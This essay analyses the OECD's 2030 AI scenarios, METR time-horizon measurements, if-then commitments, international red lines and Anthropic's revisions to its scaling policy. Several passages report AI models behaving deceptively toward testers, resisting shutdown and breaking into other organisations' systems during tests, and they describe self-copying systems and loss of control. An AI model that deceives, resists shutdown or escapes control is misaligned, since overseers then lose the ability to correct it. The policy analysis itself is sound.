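If progress accelerates, AI systems match or surpass people in most or all mental abilities. They pursue broad goals over any length of time, change their plans when circumstances change, and acquire new skills as they go. Robots still lag behind people in most jobs, except those they were designed for. The OECD compares the acceleration with DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at an ever faster rate between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. AI progress would accelerate mainly because AI systems help to develop their successors. The evidence for that was mixed in October 2025. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26 per cent more tasks. In another trial, experienced programmers were about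 20 per cent slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

All four scenarios assume that AI's different abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another. Eight variants drop that assumption or push a scenario further. In Digital-Only AI, a variant of the continuing scenario, software becomes very capable while robots stay at their 2024 level, so office work would change much sooner than construction. In Forgetful AI, systems are creative and good at monitoring their own reasoning, but cannot durably learn anything that was missing from their training data. Such a system could draft an excellent contract but keep repeating the same mistake about the client.

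Two variants go beyond the accelerating scenario. Hobbs and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as a system that scores 5 on all nine indicators, including the physical ones. Superintelligence scores above 5 on seven indicators and 5 on the other two. It might do the same intellectual work as people but faster, more accurately and on a larger scale, or do kinds of work that no person can. Hobbs and colleagues call both variants speculative, but conclude that the evidence is not strong enough to discount any of their scenarios or variants for 2030. That is a striking statement for economists and officials to publish under the name of an organisation that works by consensus, even in a working paper.

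### The arithmetic behind the software figures

Each scenario includes estimates of the time horizon of AI systems in mid-2030. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, gives the tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 per cent, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

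Hobbs and colleagues made such estimates for seven kinds of task, from science questions to driving. For software engineering, which has the best data, they used a doubling time of seven months and started from 137 minutes, METR's estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. An annex gives the rules, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

| Scenario | Time taken by each doubling | Minutes in mid-2030 | Printed as | In 40-hour weeks |
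|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 274 | 4 hours | Just over half a day |
| Slows | 30 per cent longer each time | About 3,400 | 2 days | About a week and a half |
| Continues | Seven months throughout | About 35,000 | 24 days | Nearly 15 weeks |
| Accelerates | 10 per cent shorter each time | About 5.5 million | More than 1 month | More than 40 years |

The continuing scenario is the easiest to check. Eight doublings of seven months take 56 months, the time from October 2025 to June 2030. Doubling 137 minutes eight times gives 35,072 minutes, or about 24 days. In the slowing scenario, the first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months. Together they take about 43 months, leaving 13 months, enough for about two-thirds of a fifth doubling. In the stalling scenario, 274 minutes is four hours and 34 minutes, and the OECD seems to round down throughout.

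The days in these figures are 24-hour days, and a month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), and in March 2025 it projected that AI would be able to complete tasks of that length between late 2028 and early 2031. A reader who takes "24 days" to mean about a month at the office will underestimate the figure by a factor of more than three. The paper makes this mistake easy because it describes the continuing scenario in terms of tasks that take a person roughly a month.

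The accelerating scenario depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. All future doublings would then take only 70 months in total, and on paper the horizon would become infinite in August 2031. Hobbs and colleagues stop at a horizon of one month because they think the measure breaks down for longer tasks, and they call the 10 per cent figure "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30 per cent shorter than the last, in 2034 if it were 3 per cent shorter, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

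The annex also misstates GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes in the text, while the table of starting values has 137. *tdko's shortform*, by a pseudonymous commenter, quoted METR's result as "2h17m" when it came out, which is 137 minutes, so somebody probably dropped the "h". The forecasts use the right number, so the mistake did not affect them. Starting from 217 minutes, eight doublings would have given almost 39 days, and the software figure for the continuing scenario would have been "more than 1 month", the same as for the accelerating scenario.

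### What METR measured next

In January 2026 METR changed its task set and testing software. Its estimates for older models fell, by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4, while those for recent models rose, by 55 per cent to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (METR, 2026). The OECD published its paper a few days later with a baseline on the old scale.

AI models had already passed the first of the 2030 figures by then. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a month after the paper's evidence cutoff. METR put its horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes on the old tasks, 15 minutes beyond the stalling scenario's figure for 2030, with a wide uncertainty interval of under two hours to more than twenty. On the new tasks Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, but the stalling figure also rises to a little over seven hours, which is one doubling of 214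 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that in February 2026 with about 12 hours. Depending on the tasks used, models therefore passed the 2030 figure for stalled progress either three months before the OECD published the paper or in the same month.

The next table compares METR's measurements with the OECD's fastest curve. The curve here starts from the revised 214 minutes at GPT-5's release in August 2025, which makes it higher than it would be with the OECD's own starting value.

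| System | METR's 50 per cent horizon | OECD's accelerating curve at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 7.1 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About 40 hours | About 14 hours |

Opus 4.5 was on the curve, and every later system is above it, but some of these measurements are weak. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the true value could lie below the curve. METR can find the limit of a system's ability only if the system fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. David Rein of METR wrote of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The problem was worse for Mythos Preview,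 for which METR gave only a lower limit because it considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

METR published new measurements with longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested publicly available models on work relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news outlet The Information and reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The 40 hours in the table is an interpretation of "about a working week", and the new tasks may also give a somewhat different scale. Still, going from 214 minutes to 40 hours in 13 months means one doubling every 3.7 months, close to the reported 3.6.

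Doublings on the OECD's accelerating curve do not become that short until mid-2028. The OECD had some warning that a seven-month doubling time might be too long. Infobae reported in March 2025, citing *Nature*, that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019 but every three months during 2024. The OECD used the average for the longer period, which is reasonable for one scenario but harder to defend as the starting speed of all four.

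AI systems are close to the slowing scenario's figure for 2030, a time horizon of two 24-hour days, but have not yet reached it. The figure equals 57 working hours when calculated from the paper's baseline and about 89 from the revised one. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI systems will reach both between November 2026 and January 2027. If "2 days" meant two working days, Mythos Preview would already have reached the figure in March.

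There is also some evidence that AI can speed up its own development, which the accelerating scenario depends on. METR spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause. People still direct the work. This is much better evidence than the conflicting trials of 2025, but it covers one company, relies on the company's own version of a benchmark index, and comes from a report that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as heavily redacted.

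### Could progress still stall?

The OECD can fairly reply that its scenarios are about 2030, and that one fast year does not determine what happens in the next three and a half. Hobbs and colleagues allow for AI that advances rapidly until 2027 and then reaches a plateau, and they give physical reasons why it might. In 2025 developers were increasing the computing power used to train models' reasoning about tenfold a year. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that this would catch up with all available training computing power in 2026, after which it could grow only about fourfold a year. Electricity could become the limit around 2030.

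This defence preserves the idea of a plateau but not the scenario as written. The stalling scenario describes systems "largely unchanged" from 2025, which can handle half a day of software work and need constant help. In software, that can no longer happen unless AI gets worse. A plateau that began in 2027 would leave governments with systems that can do at least a week of such work, and none of the four scenarios describes those systems spreading for three years without improving. A government that relied on the paper to prepare for stalled progress would therefore plan for less capable systems than it would face.

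The more serious objection is that METR's measure exaggerates what AI can do at work. Its standard tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results. Lee writes that real work involves other people, changing aims and disagreement over whether a job is well done. METR's latest tests support this. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI systems to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that, between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks AI could complete there at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Data on real work can also mislead, since staff choose which jobs to hand over, but they are closer to what a ministry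 of labour wants to know.

A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard. The annex estimates that horizons at 80 per cent are five to ten times shorter, which would cut Astra's week to between four and eight hours, still much longer than GPT-5's 26 minutes.

Hobbs and colleagues wrote that AI would probably progress fastest on tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and they listed ambiguous, interactive or hard-to-check tasks among those that benchmarks usually miss. But their four main scenarios assume that AI's abilities advance roughly in step, and the evidence of 2026 fits a mixture of them better. AI is ahead of the accelerating scenario on software that a computer can check, and perhaps no further than the slowing one on work that needs judgement. The closest variant, AI as a Narrow Tool, does not fit either, because it assumes that systems cannot link tasks together to reach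 a larger goal, which a system must do many times to complete a week's work.

### Planning for transformative AI

An OECD publication now treats AI that matches or surpasses people by 2030 as plausible enough to plan for, and defines it in terms that officials can discuss. That may help a civil servant who wants to put transformative AI on a minister's agenda but worries it will sound like fiction. The paper also covers the opposite case, in which a government bases its budget on an AI boom that doesn't arrive.

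It describes capabilities but does not estimate how many jobs would be lost, what would happen to tax revenue, or how a state would keep control of systems that act on their own. Suppose a ministry is designing a three-year course for young programmers that starts in 2027. If AI stalls or slows, the graduates of 2030 will use it as an assistant, and the course should teach them to define tasks precisely and check the results. If progress continues, there may be fewer jobs for beginners, and the ministry might make the course shorter and easier to combine with other subjects. These changes cost little and are compatible. If progress accelerates, nobody knows whether a beginner's programming skills will earn a living at all, and the ministry's main problem becomes how people get an income, which no change to the course would solve.

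The usual advice to choose policies that work tolerably in most scenarios can fail in the scenario with the highest stakes. The OECD asks policymakers to consider the full range of possible trajectories but does not say what to do when preparing for one extreme is expensive and would be pointless if the other occurred. How much a government should prepare then depends partly on how likely it thinks the accelerating scenario is.

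The paper's scales also stop just where transformative AI would begin. The indicators end at human level, apart from a bare "above 5" for superintelligence, and the time horizon ends at one month. For software, that limit matters more now than it did in October 2025, when only the fastest scenario exceeded it. The paper's rules can be rerun with Astra's 40 hours, a 3.6-month doubling time and the 45 months left until June 2030. If progress stalls after one more doubling, AI systems would manage two weeks of software work at a 50 per cent success rate. If progress instead slows by 30 per cent per doubling, as in the paper's slowing scenario, they would manage more than a year's work. That is beyond the OECD's scale, though the experts of 2025 considered this scenario a middle course.

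## Two rival views: limits fixed in advance, and rules that wait for evidence

The OECD's approach works only if officials notice harm while they can still correct it. Some critics think the worst AI dangers will leave no time for correction, so governments should set limits before anything goes wrong. Others think officials are poor at imagining future harms and should regulate only when evidence shows a need.

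### Harms that leave no second chance

Governments have learned to regulate most products by trial and error. Manufacturers sold cars without seat belts for decades, many people died, and legislators eventually required belts. This was slow, but it worked because crashes were visible, each one killed only a few people, and manufacturers could change the next model. Trial and error works if a harm becomes visible early, can be reversed or contained, and spreads more slowly than the government responds.

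An AI catastrophe could fail all three conditions. A system that behaves well whenever somebody tests it gives no early warning. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society post on the OECD's AI website that does not represent the OECD's official views, reports that models have already behaved deceptively and resisted shutdown. Some releases are permanent, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it processes information), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Harm could also spread quickly. A system able to copy itself between computers might do so in days, while a parliament needs months or years to pass a law.

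An invented example shows why permanence matters. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model. Publishing would bring society a benefit of 10 if the model is harmless and a harm of 100 if it is dangerous. Officials estimate an 8 per cent chance that it is dangerous. They expect that a year of tests would show whether it is, and that the delay would cut the benefit from 10 to 9.

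| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 | 1.2 |
| Test for a year, publish only if harmless | 0.92 × 9 | 8.3 |
| Publish now, if a recall could limit the damage to 5 | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 5 | 8.8 |

Publishing now has a positive average value, so a simple weighing of the odds would allow it, but testing first is far better. If a recall were possible, publishing now would be slightly better than testing first, and officials could learn as they went. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued more generally in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that a choice nobody can undo has an extra drawback, because it throws away the chance to use what people learn later. The argument depends on learning something. If a year of tests taught officials nothing, society would simply lose a year's benefit.

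Officials could still wait for the danger to appear before setting a limit. Advocates of advance limits reply with Collingridge's point that by then too many people have a stake in the technology. A limit is easier to agree on years earlier, because nobody knows yet which company it will hurt.

The OECD can accept much of this. Its Expert Group on AI Futures already asks governments to consider red lines, and the OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI in 2024. Adjustable rules can include a few fixed prohibitions, just as traffic law bans drunk driving everywhere but lets councils change street speed limits. Many AI harms also meet the three conditions reasonably well. If a hiring tool rejects older applicants, a regulator can withdraw it and the company can pay compensation. The irreversibility argument therefore supports a short list of firm limits, while most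 AI policy can follow the methods the OECD recommends. Deciding what belongs on the list and enforcing it will be difficult.

### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated AI capability or risk appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons, and has four parts:

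1. The danger is that an AI model could replace the expert adviser whom a would-be attacker lacks.
2. The tripwire is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps over 10 per cent, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky imagines somebody with a college education, about 50,000 dollars and six months, but no special expertise.
3. The safeguards are that even determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal its weights.
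4. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards must not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to stop development when a model came close to the tripwire.

Nobody can test this tripwire directly, since that would mean asking volunteers to build a weapon. Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Researchers could give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless organism, or let them consult a human expert who plays the part of a future AI, to find out where advice helps most. The cheapest and most common method is to ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. Answering these is easier than guiding a real attacker, so a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by adding the safeguards when a model gets near the tripwire.

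If-then commitments are politically attractive mainly because people who disagree about the future can sign the same promise. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such models will never arrive expects the promise to require little more than the tests. The OECD's advice to prepare for several futures has the same appeal, but an if-then commitment also specifies in advance what the government or company must do.

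The idea spread quickly, and by September 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks based on it. In a December follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) sketched possible tripwires for other dangers. He also acknowledged that the idea does not suit harms that build up through many small incidents, and he compared the existing frameworks to prototypes. He wrote that voluntary promises would not stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities, so regulation would have to follow. He thought regulators might be able to start writing it in about two years.

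### Red lines and treaties

A red line is a flat ban on an AI use or behaviour. A campaign for international red lines began at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign asks governments to agree on clear, verifiable and strongly enforced limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed its call, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

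The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples of limits but does not endorse a particular list. Some restrict what people may do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others restrict what developers may build, such as a system that can copy or substantially improve itself without human authorisation, or one that nobody can switch off after losing control of it. National governments would license and audit advanced systems under an international treaty, and an independent technical body would check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

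The campaign's precedents are mixed. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, but inspectors can find and weigh a stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the campaign also cites, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after ratifying it. A dangerous ability in an AI model is closer to the biological case, since there is little to see from outside.

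Another proposal, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024), would turn if-then commitments into a treaty between states. The signatories would act when national AI safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control. One reader complained that the article promised a solution but left its crucial details to these institutes. Another, commenting on a copy posted to the forum LessWrong, asked how countries would verify one another's compliance, and whether the plan amounted to racing to the brink in the hope of stopping there.

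The red lines campaign reports six workshops in its first six months and contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries. The same six areas of danger, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and the safety of children, came up at every workshop. That suggests people could agree on the subjects of a treaty, although the participants probably favoured red lines already. The campaign's account, written before the summer of 2026, does not mention any agreed text. The United States and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help them exchange warnings but would not prohibit anything.

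### Who sets the threshold, and what if it is wrong?

A limit is enforceable only if people can tell when somebody has crossed it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. Self-replication is fairly easy to define this way, but power-seeking is harder, because an AI system that requests more computing capacity to finish its user's project is, in a sense, seeking power.

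Policymakers and experts would set the limits, and developers would have to prove that their systems stay within them. The post concedes that developers of today's large language models probably could not prove this, and recommends that they then start over. Read literally, such a rule would keep most current AI models off the market. The campaign says red lines would allow safe innovation to continue, so either its supporters would accept much weaker proof or they have understated how much the rule would restrict.

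A threshold set too high allows harm before it triggers a response, while one set too low makes people pay for safeguards they do not need and may lead them to ignore the next alarm. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on LessWrong, imagines what a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a commitment that developers pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. AI models have since done this, and nobody paused. The essay concludes that companies should pause now. It is equally possible that the imagined threshold was too low, since a model that deceives a tester in an experiment is far from causing a catastrophe. Both explanations fit what happened, and people who had agreed on the threshold in 2020 would probably be arguing about them today.

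Anthropic, for example, had to correct a threshold in its first policy, which treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, did not call for those safeguards, and downgraded the threshold to a checkpoint that leads to more tests. The OECD's side can fairly cite this as a reason to keep rules adjustable, although Anthropic was adjusting a rule that it had to obey itself.

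### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. The company said this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

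Anthropic (2026) reports that its promise pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and in May 2025 the company put its third level of safeguards into force. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. It gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the US federal government had shown little interest in safety. Third, no company could provide the highest safeguards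 alone. RAND had judged that the strictest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

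Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards, and it still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor, so that pausing would do it little harm. That promise lapses once it no longer believes the lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have good safeguards, which it must then match. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

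In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote had always allowed an exception, at first only for an extreme emergency. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They add that the company had a reason not to announce that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have meant expensive safeguards or a pause. They prefer an honest, weaker policy to a strict one that nobody would follow, but worry that other companies will use the weaker policy as an excuse.

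Some people who had relied on the promise were angrier. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast. In the LessWrong discussion of it, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him exactly that more than a dozen times, and that a promise the company can change at any time is no commitment. The policy's amendment rules support him. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up, and the company may publish them on the day they take effect. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had revised the new policy four more times.

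Anthropic eventually slowed down without a trigger. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would delay the start of training its next model by six weeks, pause the general release of new advanced models, and wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular danger had prompted the six-week delay. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company had raised 81 billion dollars in a stock-market flotation less than two weeks earlier. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This suggests that investors did not see a short delay as ruinous, though one day's share price is weak evidence.

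The company chose the length of this delay and can end it, though an advocate of flexible judgement could still cite it as proof that a company can slow down without a rule. Even Amodei (2026) does not think voluntary delay is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asks for legislation that includes compulsory testing and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

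How much legislation would help depends on what companies want. If each would prefer a general pause to a race but fears being the only one to stop, they mainly need proof that the others have stopped. If each would rather race ahead while the others wait, only a penalty will hold them back. A law with inspections and fines could deal with both problems, unlike a voluntary promise. Anthropic's case is therefore good evidence against relying on company promises but provides little evidence about binding limits, which nobody has tried in this area. New laws in California and New York and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act require developers to publish their own frameworks for catastrophic risk, which leaves the choice of thresholds mostly to the companies.

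The OECD's approach relies heavily on codes of conduct and other voluntary instruments, which competition can weaken in the same way. Governments also compete, so a country that fears losing to a rival may drop a limit for the same reason Anthropic did.

### The case against regulating imagined harms

Anticipation can also lead governments astray. In *If and Then* (2007), the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethical debates about nanotechnology, and his criticism applies easily to AI. Such debates begin with something that might happen, for example that brain implants could one day make some people much cleverer than others, and then turn to what society must do about it. Along the way, people start treating the possibility as a certainty and discuss how to regulate a device that nobody knows how to build. Nordmann thinks moral attention is scarce, and that this kind of speculation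 diverts it from real problems.

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. A parliament that spends its few hours on AI discussing superintelligence may miss the next case like this.

An if-then commitment is worded almost like the statements Nordmann criticises, but it avoids part of his objection because the "then" applies only if the "if" comes true. It still takes up experts' attention, since they must design the tests and safeguards now. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that nobody can know which problems deserve attention without first thinking about some that may never arise. This is a good argument against banning speculation, but it does not answer Nordmann's warning that possibilities come to be treated as certainties.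 The OECD's scenarios guard against this by placing four futures side by side, including one where AI stalls, but only as long as ministers remember all four.

The most influential version of this scepticism about AI comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects, but only over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, about forty years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, governments will have time to notice problems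 and respond.

They are also sceptical of controlling danger inside the model. A model asked to write a polite email to an employee cannot tell whether the sender is a manager or a fraudster, so they think it is better to improve the filters that catch fraudulent mail. They object most strongly to policies that keep powerful models in a few hands. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and make society depend on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone.

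Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research and monitoring how people use AI, and to build resilience. They favour measures that help whether or not AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring reports of accidents, and helping people who defend computer networks use AI. The OECD's advice is similar but puts more weight on anticipation.

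The serious conflict is over measures that help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor support the open release of models because it promotes competition and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. They admit that, if they are wrong about the future, such measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control. In the invented example above, open release is the only choice that cannot be reversed, so a government has to judge how likely the dangerous future is before it decides whether to publish the weights.

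In 2026, AI progressed quickly on software tasks whose results can be checked and more slowly on messier real work, which gives their central prediction mixed support. Slow adoption also gives little protection against accidents during development. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during their developers' own tests.

The United States government has made light regulation its stated policy. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and the White House's AI Action Plan of that July describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". An executive order in December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with it. These documents are mainly about growth and competition with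 China, so they rest less than Nordmann's argument on doubts about foresight. In September 2026 the government chose an agreement under which leading companies police themselves. The United States belongs to the OECD, which may be one reason the OECD's advice on red lines is so cautious.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote with Bengio as chair, describes the choice between acting early and waiting as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may impose rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to reduce the risk, particularly if AI's abilities improve suddenly.

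This is the best short reply to those who want to wait, because it treats waiting as a choice with its own risks. Anthropic's laboratory trial illustrates one of them. If a study of a model takes a year and developers release better models every few months, the evidence always describes an outdated model, and a government that insists on proof about current models would never get it. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell add in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof favours the companies that hold most of the evidence. They recommend rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, document risks and report incidents.

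The dilemma is sharper for some measures than for others. Suppose a precaution would prevent a loss of 100 if a danger proves real. If the precaution costs 1, it is worth taking when the danger is more than 1 per cent likely, but if it costs 50, the danger must be more than 50 per cent likely. A duty to report serious accidents costs little and is easy to repeal, so a government needs little evidence to introduce it. A ban on training larger models would be expensive and might drive developers abroad, so it needs much more evidence, unless the harm is so large that even a small probability justifies the cost. Advocates of advance limits think this exception applies to AI, while advocates of waiting think it could be used to justify restrictions against any sufficiently frightening scenario.

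The *International AI Safety Report* describes two ways in which governments and companies try to avoid the dilemma. One is an early-warning system, in which new evidence of a risk triggers specific safeguards, as in an if-then commitment. The other requires developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Both reduce the need to predict risks correctly in advance, but they still need tests with clear results and someone with the authority to act on them.

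### What each view would have a government do

The table shows what each view would recommend to a medium-sized OECD country planning the coming year. It simplifies both views, since Narayanan and Kapoor would support more monitoring than the United States government might, and some supporters of red lines would also welcome sandboxes.

| Decision | Fix limits in advance | Wait for evidence | OECD approach |
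|---|---|---|---|
| New AI law | Ban a short list of uses and abilities | Apply existing law on fraud, liability and product safety | Write rules about outcomes, with a review date |
| Testing advanced models | Make it compulsory, and name the result that blocks release | Fund research and collect accident reports | Use tests to inform a diagnosis, then let ministers decide |
| Publishing model weights | Forbid it above a set threshold | Allow it, for competition and defence | Judge by the state of the technology |
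| Extra staff | Inspectors and evaluators | Cybersecurity teams and technical advisers | A foresight unit and regulators who can run trials |
| Work abroad | Open treaty negotiations | Resist binding rules and share research | Agree on definitions, standards and non-binding norms |

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much growth to give up for safety. Four others are about facts, and evidence could narrow them.

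1. **Do scenarios improve decisions if nobody attaches probabilities to them?** The OECD thinks they do. Supporters of advance limits need only know that a catastrophe is possible, but sceptics suspect that a vivid story gets more attention than its likelihood deserves.
2. **Do warnings come early enough, and do governments act on them?** The OECD's approach needs both. Supporters of advance limits expect governments to explain a warning away unless they have already agreed what it means, while those who prefer to wait expect most warnings to be false alarms.
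3. **Can governments change rules as fast as AI changes?** If they can, advance limits are less necessary. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, even ordinary legislation may be fast enough.
4. **Does foresight lead governments to bind themselves to anything?** Supporters of advance limits suspect that it produces reports in place of decisions. Those who prefer to wait have the opposite fear, that a ministry with a foresight unit will find futures to regulate.

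## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The OECD does not assign probabilities to its four AI scenarios for 2030. It does accept probabilities in principle, since it expects its foresight unit's forecasting exercises to help governments set priorities. A minister who reads the scenarios has to find probabilities elsewhere or choose a policy without them.

### Why scenario writers leave the odds out

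The usual reason for not assigning probabilities to scenarios is deep uncertainty. AI has only one history, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the odds. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for officials in all departments, treats estimates of likelihood as outside its scope. The office argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities".

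There is also a technical reason for leaving out probabilities. A probability needs an event that will clearly happen or not happen, and a scenario is a story. The British scenarios overlap, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of all five or to move from one to another. The scenarios are also detailed. In the gentlest, Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, the market for AI shares corrects itself, populist parties campaign against AI, and China narrows the American lead. The chance that all of this happens as written is close to zero, and each added detail makes it smaller. An official who asks about the likelihood of Slow Burn probably wants to know something less specific, such as whether progress will slow before 2030.

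Scenario writers also worry that a busy official may skip a scenario labelled 5 per cent likely. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, considered giving likelihoods for the scenarios in *The future of AI* but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

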